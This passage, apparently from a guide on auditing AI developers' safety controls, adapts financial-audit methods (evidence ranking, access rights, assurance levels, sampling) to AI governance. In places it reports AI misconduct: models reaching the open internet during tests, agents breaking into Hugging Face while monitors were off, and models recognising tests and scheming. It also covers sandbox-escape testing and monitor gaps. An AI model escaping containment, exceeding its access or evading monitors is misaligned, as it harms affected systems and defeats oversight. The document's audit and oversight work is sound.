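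If an alert has never fired, either nothing has gone wrong or the alert is broken. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore has auditors test alerts by introducing artificial changes in a model's behavior, simulating a loss of performance or creating a mismatch between versions. The auditors then check that an alert fires in time, has the right severity and reaches the right team. Like the test message in the biology example, this tests the control, but it also tests the monitoring of the control.

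Exception records cover emergency changes, temporary restrictions and approvals given after the fact. Under the guidelines, auditors should compare these records with monitoring alerts, incident logs and customers' complaints. If the incident log shows an emergency change to a filter and the exception records have no entry for it, the records are incomplete. Auditors should also check that someone closed each temporary exception when it was no longer needed, because a flag that an engineer sets for a week of testing can stay on for a year without anyone deciding to keep it on.

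Gomez and colleagues suggest checking release records for cases where the company's framework stopped or substantially changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns or dissent. One stopped release shows that the framework has affected a release decision at least once. Finding none is harder to interpret, since the company may have had no dangerous release to stop. The auditor can learn more by comparing each release with the numerical limits in force at the time.

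Incident files can be incomplete even when nobody has hidden anything. In an invented audit finding that Gomez and colleagues give as a model, the company's routine deletion schedule had removed the conversations before investigators needed them, so nobody could establish the cause of the incident.

An auditor can't draw a conclusion from the number of records searched without knowing which records were left out. After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked the company which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether there had been any other incidents. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, mistook the number of runs reviewed for the number with unintended internet access. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.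 It dated from January, but the company did not discover it until August, and finding all four took a scan of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Catalogues don't always provide precise criteria. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors check whether alert thresholds are "appropriate" and samples "representative", but the guidelines usually leave this to professional judgment and don't give a figure. The auditor still needs precise criteria from another source, such as the company's own 24-hour limit.

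### Which evidence wins when items disagree

The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, gives general rules for judging reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. The company's own data are more reliable when its controls over them are effective, and auditors who use the data must test either those controls or the data's accuracy and completeness.

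The PCAOB also ranks tests of controls from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again. Watching ranks low because it covers only the time of the visit, and people may work more carefully when an auditor is present. "Documents" here means records produced by the control's operation, such as a signed approval, because a policy doesn't show that anyone followed it.

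Suppose a company's policy requires cases to be closed within 24 hours, the log shows that one stayed open for 30, and the head of the review team says her staff never miss the deadline. The log is better evidence of what happened than the policy or the interview, but the policy sets the standard by which 30 hours is a failure.

Before reporting a failure, though, the auditor has to find out why the items disagree. California's summer time is seven hours behind universal time. If the server that flags cases uses California time and the review system uses universal time, the true delay was 23 hours and the team met its deadline. The auditor can check by sending a test case and timing it on her own clock. If the two systems' clocks don't match, she has to recalculate every other review time from the same log, including those that looked fine. The PCAOB's standard on evidence requires auditors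 to resolve such inconsistencies and consider their effect on the rest of the audit.

The best evidence depends on which of the four questions the auditor is asking. Policy and design documents are the best evidence of what the company intended. A live test is the best evidence that a control is on now. If the exported settings show an active classifier but the test message goes through unflagged, the auditor should believe the test. She needs dated logs and change histories to establish what happened in March, because a live test can't show that. Comparing harm with the control on and off is better evidence of the control's effect than any number of records showing that it ran.

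Logs are strong evidence only if nobody could have changed them without detection. *AGENTSAFE*, a framework from IBM, would tie every action an AI agent takes to a cryptographically secured chain of evidence, so that later tampering could be detected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which describes the proposal, also warns that logs can become targets for attackers because they contain users' inputs and other sensitive details. Protection against tampering cannot recover events that the system never recorded. Anthropic's contractor traffic, for example, would have been missing from even a perfectly secure log of flagged requests. If another system shows activity that a log does not, the auditor should treat the missing entry as a gap in the evidence, not as proof that nothing happened.

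Interviews come last in the PCAOB's order, and the board does not accept them alone as proof that a control is effective. They are much more useful for revealing that a control has failed, which the board notes generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves, so an interview without complaints proves little. But if a staff reviewer mentions that the team clears the whole queue on Friday afternoons, the auditor knows to check the closing times for those afternoons.

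## Which access rights does an auditor need?

An auditor might hear that reviewers clear their whole queue on Friday afternoons. She can check this only if the company lets her pull the records for those afternoons. A company can promise "full access" to its documents and still refuse this request, because "access" covers at least seven separate rights. The examples in the table use the invented company with the pathogen classifier.

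| Right | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| To read records | Who raised the classifier's threshold, when, and with whose approval |
| To test the live system | Whether the classifier is running now on every route to the model |
| To vary controls or switch them off | How much harm the classifier prevents, and what the model would do without it |
| To interview staff | How people handle flagged cases when no record shows it |
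| To choose samples | Whether the cases she read resemble the ones she didn't |
| To return after a change | Whether a promised repair works, and whether her earlier conclusion still holds |
| To publish | Nothing, but outside readers get no finding they can rely on |

The right to choose samples is easy to overlook. Suppose the auditor has time to read 300 of the company's 9,000 flagged cases, of which staff closed 90 late. If she draws the 300 at random, she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one late case. If the company picks them, it can hand over 300 that were closed on time, without altering any records. A company can also bias an audit by choosing its date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that a developer free to decide when a review happens may invite evaluators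 when it expects good results.

An auditor without the right to switch off controls often can't tell whether the model or the filter stopped a harmful request. Brundage and colleagues add that nobody can put an upper bound on a system's risk without testing a version that has no guardrails.

The right to publish can also be partial. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause", which would let a developer block publication of the findings, so the public would know only that a review took place. Developers might agree to more reviews on those terms, but readers could wrongly assume from the announcement that the result was good.

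### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for access describe how far an outsider can see into a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, produced with Google's support, uses three grades. With **black-box access**, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers, but gets only basic documentation. **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own examples (fine-tuning). **White-box access** covers the weights, the internal activity they produce, the training data and the developer's own design and test documents.

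Hurel and colleagues note that the terms for levels of access vary between jurisdictions, organisations and agreements. If an audit report gives only the term, readers can't tell exactly what access the auditor had.

In 2024, evaluations were often black-box, and researchers were still arguing over whether that was enough. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) introduced a joint paper of the same name by Stephen Casper and others. Hurel and colleagues summarise the joint paper's objections: an evaluator can try only a limited number of inputs, her choice of inputs can bias the result, and she may misidentify what caused an answer if she doesn't know how the model is designed. Apollo Research (2026) has since added that models' ability to recognise tests is another reason to examine their internals.

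These are good arguments about models, but the grades don't carry over to settings and decisions. An auditor who has the full weights of the chatbot company's model has white-box access on the usual scale, but the weights don't contain the classifier's threshold or the name of the engineer who raised it. An auditor who can read the change log but can't send the model requests can find both, although the same scale puts that auditor below black-box access.

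Casper and his co-authors partly anticipated this, because they also asked for information from outside the model, including its training process and safety filters. Hurel and colleagues go further and treat configuration as a separate type of access. In their scheme, a black-box evaluator may get basic documentation of the settings, a grey-box evaluator sees the system prompts, and a white-box evaluator sees everything, including deployment settings. But they put input and output filters under a different heading, together with network connections and tools for running code. Neither heading lists change histories, approvals or exceptions, so an auditor with the highest grade of configuration access could see every current value without knowing who chose it.

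It matters whether the company tells the auditor a setting's value, gives her an export, lets her read the value from the running system herself, or lets her change it on a copy of the system and measure the result.

Access to settings also appears to be less dangerous than access to a model's internals. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to a list of threats. They gave access to settings no "high" ratings, the ability to modify a model's internals four, and plain querying one, because querying lets people search for jailbreaks. The ratings are only indicative and draw partly on the judgment of the experts RUSI consulted. Still, a company that already lets outsiders query its model would need a specific reason to refuse to show them its settings.

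### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which relate confidence in an audit's conclusion to the audit's duration, access and methods. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, with safety classifiers on and off; some internal information | Private tests, limited red-teaming, document review, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment |
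| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; decision and incident records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; comparing release checklists and escalation logs with policy | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
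| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Automated monitoring for changes; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams; logs that reveal tampering; short-notice inspections | Hardware checks; unannounced visits; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the verification methods | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

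For a governance configuration, the biggest step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and can't detect a gap between its documents and its practice, so she can say little about operating effectiveness. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself. In one of the paper's examples, AAL-2 auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

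AAL-2 still relies on the sampled areas being representative. Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, and an AAL-2 auditor would have found this only if her sample had included those platforms. At AAL-3, every activity is in scope unless someone gives a reason to exclude it. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues would use it, for example, to check whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

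They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, though these estimates carry "very high uncertainty". In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

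The AAL scale is useful shorthand, but it combines rights that a company can grant separately. In the first on-site trial at Anthropic, in March 2026, one evaluator spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring. The trial was as long as an AAL-1 audit, but it gave the evaluator deeper access to a much narrower subject. No single level describes that combination, so a report on such work should list the rights the evaluator had.

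### The case for employee-like access

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, and they usually work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues want this access to match that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

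The main argument for giving auditors internal access is that some controls exist only inside the company, and figures sent to outsiders can conceal gaps in them. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of internal agent traffic. Yet its monitors of models' written reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. To find such a gap beforehand, an evaluator would have had to ask which kinds of activity were missed, or whether the calculation had included those tests. Evaluators with access to the rules that assign traffic to monitors could have looked this up.

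Charnock and colleagues note that if a developer rebuilt its internal systems for remote evaluators, the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the developer would have to keep updating it as models, tools and permissions changed. On site, an evaluator can ask the engineer who built a system why a number looks odd, then request any missing data. She can also compare what the company has told her with what she sees. After an incident, she can start work sooner because she already knows the systems and has signed the agreements.

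Apollo Research similarly argues for letting outsiders assess training runs, during which a model may learn to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals its developer didn't intend. The company concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could. But few developers specialise in detecting scheming, and an outside group could build that expertise once and apply it at several companies. This would work only if such assessments became normal practice, because one cooperative developer couldn't support a specialist group. Apollo Research does this kind of testing itself, so it would benefit from the change.

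#### Where to begin

Charnock and colleagues prioritize three areas of developers' internal use of AI. One is *internal agent monitoring*, where evaluators would check which traffic the monitors cover, how reliably they catch harmful behavior, and whether someone reviews the flags in time. Evaluators would need to test the whole sequence from monitor to reviewer, because a later filter may discard a case that the monitor correctly flagged.

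The second area, *security controls and permissions*, concerns what an agent could do if monitoring failed. Evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, and see whether anyone notices. They could also check whether agents can obtain passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require, and how staff approve requests for wider permissions. As of September 2026, the paper's authors knew of no trial of such an assessment.

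*Model alignment* falls mostly under model audits. Evaluators would test versions of a model saved during training, since a bad tendency can appear partway through and be invisible in the finished model. The work also includes reviewing company rules, such as those for deciding whether it is still safe to try out a possibly misaligned model on staff.

#### Seven questions to settle beforehand

The paper sets out seven design questions: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and to whom they report serious concerns. It recommends that evaluators be able to examine at least the three priority areas. It also recommends that they combine direct access to systems with interviews and documents, so they can check each source against the others.

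Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, like that of the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. A fixed end date makes costs predictable, but it can discourage an evaluator from following an unexpected lead in the last week. Until a permanent presence is possible, they suggest regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. However, many of the events that should trigger an extra visit are visible only to the company. Unannounced visits would show more of normal practice, but they are hard to combine with vetting visitors and preparing secure equipment.

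The terms should also allow for unforeseen needs. A developer would grant any request for relevant information unless it had a specific reason to refuse and explained that reason to the evaluator. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. They would take their findings to a named senior employee, then bring serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In the paper, escalation to a government is a later step, for cases in which the company's own oversight has failed.

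Evaluators who work among a company's staff may grow close to the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that fellow evaluators who don't work there review the findings. Employees may also move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see, so an evaluator who reads the company's chat system may still miss some conversations.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have reasons to hesitate before granting auditors access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly. The methods may reveal sensitive information or rely on trade secrets, and the company may have no safe way to share its infrastructure. Repeating tests in full also takes a lot of time and computing power, and few organisations are qualified to do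 it.

These objections are strongest against sending systems off-site. If a company can't safely share its infrastructure, that is a reason for the evaluator to work on the company's premises. The report also excludes broader AI auditing from its scope, and its concerns about computing have little bearing on reading a change log or an exception record. A more basic disagreement is over who decides when and how deeply to assess. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". If the developer chooses those times and depths, the auditor loses the right to choose her samples and perhaps the right to return.

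Hurel and colleagues describe the security risks in more detail. Someone with access could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or find ways around its safeguards. Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after the work ends, make every other risk worse. One of their examples is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta distributed it to approved researchers in 2023. This is good evidence against handing out copies of weights, but much weaker evidence against letting an auditor read records on the company's premises. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their real-world examples don't necessarily involve evaluators and that some of the threats are hypothetical.

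An evaluator working on site also learns things by accident. She may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product or pick up an engineering technique that nobody has written down. Charnock and colleagues respond that a contract can make an evaluator wait before joining a competitor, while an employee may be free to join one at once. With strict enough terms, the evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee.

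Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach, and a court could demand an auditor's findings in the same way. While assessments remain voluntary, companies that refuse them avoid this risk and gain an advantage over competitors that agree. Illinois has begun to narrow that advantage with a law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the remaining risk, because people would not be reassured by an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing.

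Audits also require money for the auditors' fees and time from staff. When outside evaluators investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, their AI-assisted analysis alone used about $400,000 of computing, within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. That incident was unusually large, with more than a million messages to examine. An audit of who may change a threshold would need far less computing, but engineers would still have to spend time explaining the system.

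### How to let an auditor in safely

Most compromises limit what leaves the company rather than what the auditor sees. The simplest is **on-site review**. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room with read-only access to the relevant systems. In US patent cases, experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. They can't take copies away, and someone logs every inspection. An AI company could let an auditor search its complete change history on the same terms. Charnock and colleagues think companies might grant more access on site if auditors couldn't take copies away.

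A **clean room** is an isolated physical or digital space for sensitive material. Companies planning a merger use one to compare confidential figures before the deal closes, often with a "clean team" that takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only some auditors, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to see. The auditor would have to trust the summary, so she would need a way to test the system that wrote it.

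With **issued devices**, the auditor works on a laptop that the company secures and monitors, which makes data harder to steal and access easier to cut off. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically and checks for forgotten accounts when the work ends. But the company can also see which records the auditor opens and which tests she prepares. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test loses its value once the developer knows the questions. Brundage and colleagues likewise want test environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the work. Someone outside the audited team could hold the activity logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

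A live test that attacks a working monitor can set off false alarms, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers label the evaluators' traffic and filter out the alerts. But if the staff who review flagged cases can see the label, the auditor learns only how they treat cases they know are tests. The developer should remove the auditor's cases from its statistics only after staff have reviewed them.

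Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs programs on data even the machine's operator can't read. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and only the agreed results come out. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that weren't in public use. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also look for technical safeguards that would let evaluators study a model's internals remotely.

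Enclaves are useful for testing the pathogen classifier, where neither side wants to reveal its material. They don't help much in finding out why an engineer changed the threshold, because the auditor needs a change record and a conversation for that. A locked room and a read-only login are enough for this work, and both are available now. An auditor who wants to raise the threshold herself needs the right to change a system, which is riskier. The company can limit the risk by giving her an isolated copy, or by having its own engineer make the change while she watches.

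A company may still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly. They think that, as in other fields, auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses without adequate justification. If the chatbot company won't show its exception records, for example, the auditor shouldn't conclude that it made no exceptions, and her report should say what the company withheld.

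## Which methods come from financial auditing?

Accountants have settled rules for choosing controls, sampling records, grading failures and responding when a company withholds records. The rules closest to an AI auditor's needs come from the audit of internal controls over financial reporting, which large US-listed companies must undergo under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. These controls are the approvals, checks and access limits that should keep wrong figures out of the accounts. Companies undergo this audit in addition to the audit of their accounts, in which the auditor judges whether the published figures are right.

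A company can pass an audit of its financial statements and fail an audit of its internal controls. The PCAOB notes in AS 2201, its standard for auditing internal controls, that a serious weakness may exist even when the accounts contain no serious error. The standard also bars auditors from inferring that a control works from the absence of errors. Both points apply unchanged to AI, since a year without a known misuse of a chatbot is weak evidence that its filters work. Brundage and colleagues also compare system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, to financial statements, and safety and security measures to internal controls.

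### From "what could go wrong?" to a graded weakness

The PCAOB has auditors work from the top down. The auditor starts with the accounts as a whole, identifies the figures that could be seriously wrong, and asks "what could go wrong?" for each one. She then looks for the controls that should prevent those errors. If she started from the company's own list of controls, she could check every control on it without noticing that a necessary one was missing.

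At the invented chatbot company, the risk is that a user gets usable help in making a pathogen. The auditor follows a request through the company's systems and marks each point where that could happen. The classifier might miss the request, or the request might arrive by a route the classifier doesn't cover. An engineer might have loosened the threshold, or a reviewer might close the case without reading it. Auditors must also consider whether managers can override the controls, for example whether an executive could release a model that has failed its release test.

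Next, the auditor chooses which controls to test. A broad control counts only if it is precise enough to catch the error in question, so a monthly safety committee can't substitute for a working classifier. She can usually skip a control that duplicates another, but the PCAOB doesn't allow this where redundancy is itself the aim, as it often is in AI safety. Developers put a classifier in front of a model that already refuses harmful requests, and monitoring behind both, because they expect each to fail sometimes. The auditor therefore has to test every layer and check whether the same request gets through all of them.

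The auditor then tests the design and operation of the controls she has chosen. An AI auditor should be wary here of two practices that work well enough in accounting.

In the US, an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls applies to a single date, the end of the financial year. The auditor needs evidence that each control worked for a sufficient time before then, but this can be less than the whole year. If the company replaced a faulty control early enough, the auditor needn't test the old one. Investors lose little by this, because the auditor checks the year's figures separately. But Anthropic's classifiers failed to run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, until April 2026, and an opinion dated 31 December 2026 could be clean without mentioning this. An AI auditor should therefore report on a whole period rather than a single date. Yearly audits may also be too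 infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models were coming out about every 110 days, so three could appear between one audit and the next.

The other practice is relying on earlier tests of fully automated controls, which the PCAOB allows if the auditor confirms that the program hasn't changed and that the company's controls over program changes work. This is sensible for software that calculates interest but unsafe for probes like Shire and Kim's, which can fail when the company updates the model. The PCAOB does warn that an automated control may depend on related data, such as a table of interest rates, and an auditor of AI systems could treat the underlying model as one of those dependencies. Even then, a test can go out of date when nothing at the company has changed, because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, assurance about a model decays quickly as jailbreaks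 improve.

Finally, the auditor grades what she has found. The last column gives invented examples.

| Grade | Meaning in financial reporting | Whom the auditor tells | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control doesn't let staff prevent or detect errors in time | Management | A threshold change has an approval but no stated reason |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee reporting | The board's audit committee as well | Two engineers who changed teams can still edit the threshold, though neither has |
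| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error | Management, the audit committee and, through her opinion, the public | One route to the model bypasses the classifier, and nothing else on it would stop a harmful request |

An auditor who finds even one material weakness must give an adverse opinion, meaning that the auditor has concluded the company's controls are not effective. Several lesser deficiencies can together amount to a material weakness.

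The auditor grades a gap by the failures it could let through, whether or not any occurred. By this rule, Anthropic's finding of no clearly concerning misuse in its contractors' traffic wouldn't have lowered the gap's grade. Another control might have lowered it, but only if that control was precise enough to stop a serious failure by itself. The auditor would have needed tests showing that the model's own refusals met that standard.

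Financial auditors don't have to search for lesser deficiencies, so the PCAOB forbids them to report that they noted none. Such a statement would falsely reassure readers, and an AI assessor who writes "no other issues found" after a narrow test misleads them in the same way.

### Materiality without a unit of money

A fact is material if it could reasonably change a decision by someone who relies on the report. Accountants express this as a sum of money. Suppose an auditor decides that errors totalling $5 million would matter to investors. If one division overstates its profit by $3 million and another by $4 million, the errors are material together, though neither would be on its own. The auditor can also decide before starting which divisions are too small to matter.

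AI harms have no common unit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. There is no way to calculate how many dependent users would be as serious as one stolen model. Even within one kind of harm, counting can mislead. The PCAOB treats the volume of activity exposed to a weakness as a sign of its size, but 100 unscreened exchanges would be worse than 133 million if all 100 came from someone building a weapon.

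An AI auditor can still set a separate limit for each harm, in words, before seeing the evidence. For pathogens, it might be "any route by which one person can send the model repeated unscreened requests". The PCAOB also has a fallback test that needs no sum of money, in which the auditor considers whether the weakness would prevent "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs" from being reasonably confident in the records. That leaves a lot to judgment, and two AI auditors might disagree. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would at least show how large the problem is.

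### Limited assurance, reasonable assurance and management's word

The IAASB defines its two levels of assurance by how much risk the auditor accepts of reaching the wrong conclusion. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce that risk to "an acceptably low level". Limited assurance allows a higher risk, but the result must still raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

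Reasonable and limited assurance require different kinds of work as well as different amounts. For reasonable assurance, an auditor must examine the controls behind the information she is checking and confirm that they exist, which takes more than asking staff. If she relies on those controls, she must also test that they operate. For limited assurance, she identifies the areas where a serious error is likely and concentrates on them. If she finds something suspicious, she must keep investigating until she can conclude either that a serious error is unlikely or that there is one.

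Brundage and colleagues borrow the name "limited assurance" for AAL-1, the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels, but acknowledge that some other fields' standards wouldn't count such work as an audit. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to a limited engagement for that reason, whereas on the AAL scale, less access leads to a lower level. A reader who sees "AAL-1" on a report therefore can't tell whether everyone agreed that a light check was enough or the company refused a deeper one. The report should also state the level agreed at the start.

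At either level, auditors take management's word for some things, and accountants get it in writing. In an audit of internal controls, the PCAOB requires managers to sign a letter accepting responsibility for the controls. In it, they also state that they have disclosed every deficiency they found and any fraud involving senior managers, and say whether the controls have changed since the date of the opinion. If they refuse to sign, the auditor can't give an opinion.

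In its letter, the chatbot company might state that it has listed every route to the model, disclosed every exception it knows of, and not changed the audited settings since the tests. The last statement would give some protection against configuration drift, but only until the date of the report. The letter also makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody asked. But managers can vouch only for what they know. While Anthropic's contractor gap went unnoticed, its managers could have signed an honest letter saying that the classifiers ran everywhere they should. A signature also won't stop managers who are determined to lie, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

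### When the company refuses access

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish edition of the international standard ISA 705, sets out what an auditor of accounts does when managers withhold evidence. If the chatbot company refused to show its exception records, an auditor following the standard would first ask managers to lift the restriction. If they refused, she would tell the board and look for the evidence elsewhere, for instance by comparing emergency changes in the incident log with the change history. If that failed, she would consider what problems could be going undetected without the records.

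| | Material but confined to one area | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion: sound "except for" the errors | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified opinion: sound "except for the possible effects" of what is missing | No opinion (a disclaimer), or withdrawal from the audit |

A problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the whole, or is fundamental to readers' understanding. Missing exception records would probably be pervasive, because an exception can suspend any of the company's rules. The auditor has to explain in her report why she lacks the evidence. If she disclaims an opinion on the whole, she can't give a clean opinion on one part in the same report.

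The PCAOB is stricter about audits of internal controls. If the company restricts the auditor's work, she must withdraw or disclaim an opinion, and cannot issue a qualified one. If she disclaims, she must not list the tests she performed, because the list might "overshadow the disclaimer". In an AI audit report, a long account of successful red-teaming can similarly distract readers from a sentence saying that the company withheld records.

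AI auditors would be unwise to copy the stricter rule now. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. If auditors had to disclaim an opinion after every restriction, readers would lose most of the findings that outsiders can make. The qualified opinion in IAASA's standard is a better fit for now, as long as the report displays the exception as prominently as the conclusion.

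Brundage and colleagues go further than either standard by proposing that auditors should draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal. An accountant needs evidence of serious errors to give an adverse opinion, and responds to a refusal alone with a disclaimer. This works because a listed company has to explain a disclaimer to its investors. An AI company that volunteers for an audit has less to fear from one, so an adverse inference may be necessary to deter refusals. Under the IAASB's rules, an auditor must also turn down an engagement before it begins if the proposed terms would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit.

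### What a clean sample proves

Auditors seldom read every record. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to only some of the items in a group in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole group. Calculating what the sample shows about the group is simple when the auditor finds no failures.

Suppose a control fails in a proportion p of all cases. The chance that one randomly chosen record shows no failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all show none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would be a 5 per cent fluke. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

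p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of n items contains no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate is the rate at which such a sample would turn up 5 per cent of the time. At any higher rate, it would turn up less often. For samples of more than a few dozen, the bound is close to 3 divided by n.

| Randomly chosen records, all without failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
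|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Financial auditors typically use sample sizes near the top of this table. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms about their tests of controls. The firms that gave figures typically expected no failures when planning their samples, mostly wanted 90 to 95 per cent confidence, and tolerated failure rates of 5 to 10 per cent. These choices lead to samples of 22 to 59 records.

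One failure in a sample of 60 raises the upper bound from 4.9 to about 7.7 per cent. The firms disagreed about what to do after finding a failure. Two said that an auditor could double the sample and accept the control if no more failures appeared. Another said it usually didn't enlarge the sample, because a larger one would probably contain more failures. Christensen and colleagues also found that five firms let auditors pick records "haphazardly", without a random method, and the formula doesn't apply to samples picked this way.

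#### Invoices and catastrophes

Suppose a company pays 10,000 invoices a year, averaging $1,000, and each needs a second signature. The auditor checks 60 and finds that all have one. About 490 of the 10,000 could still lack the second signature, but they would be worth about $490,000, far below the $5 million that would matter to investors. Most would be genuine bills. The auditor also checks the amounts in the accounts by other means, and the company can try to recover a wrong payment.

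Now suppose the chatbot company made 2,000 changes to its settings in a year. The auditor draws 60 at random and finds that the right person approved every one. The bound is the same, so nearly 100 changes could have gone through without approval. One of them might be a change to a flag like the one that switched off Anthropic's blocking, and a random sample of 60 has a 3 per cent chance of including it.

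A larger sample doesn't help enough. If even one failure in a million is unacceptable, the auditor needs about three million clean records to rule out a higher rate, and she can't undo an answer that has already helped someone make a weapon. The formula also describes only ordinary records drawn at random, whereas an attacker searches for a request that causes a failure and can then reuse it.

Accountants have a partial remedy. In tests of amounts, all six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues required or encouraged auditors to check every item larger than the error they could tolerate and to sample only the rest. An AI auditor can likewise read every change that loosened or switched off a safeguard. For simple questions she may not need a sample, because software can check, for example, whether each of the 2,000 changes has an approval dated before it took effect. A person still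 has to judge whether a reviewer was right to close a case, and for that the auditor should read more of the difficult cases than a random sample would include.

### Totals that have to agree

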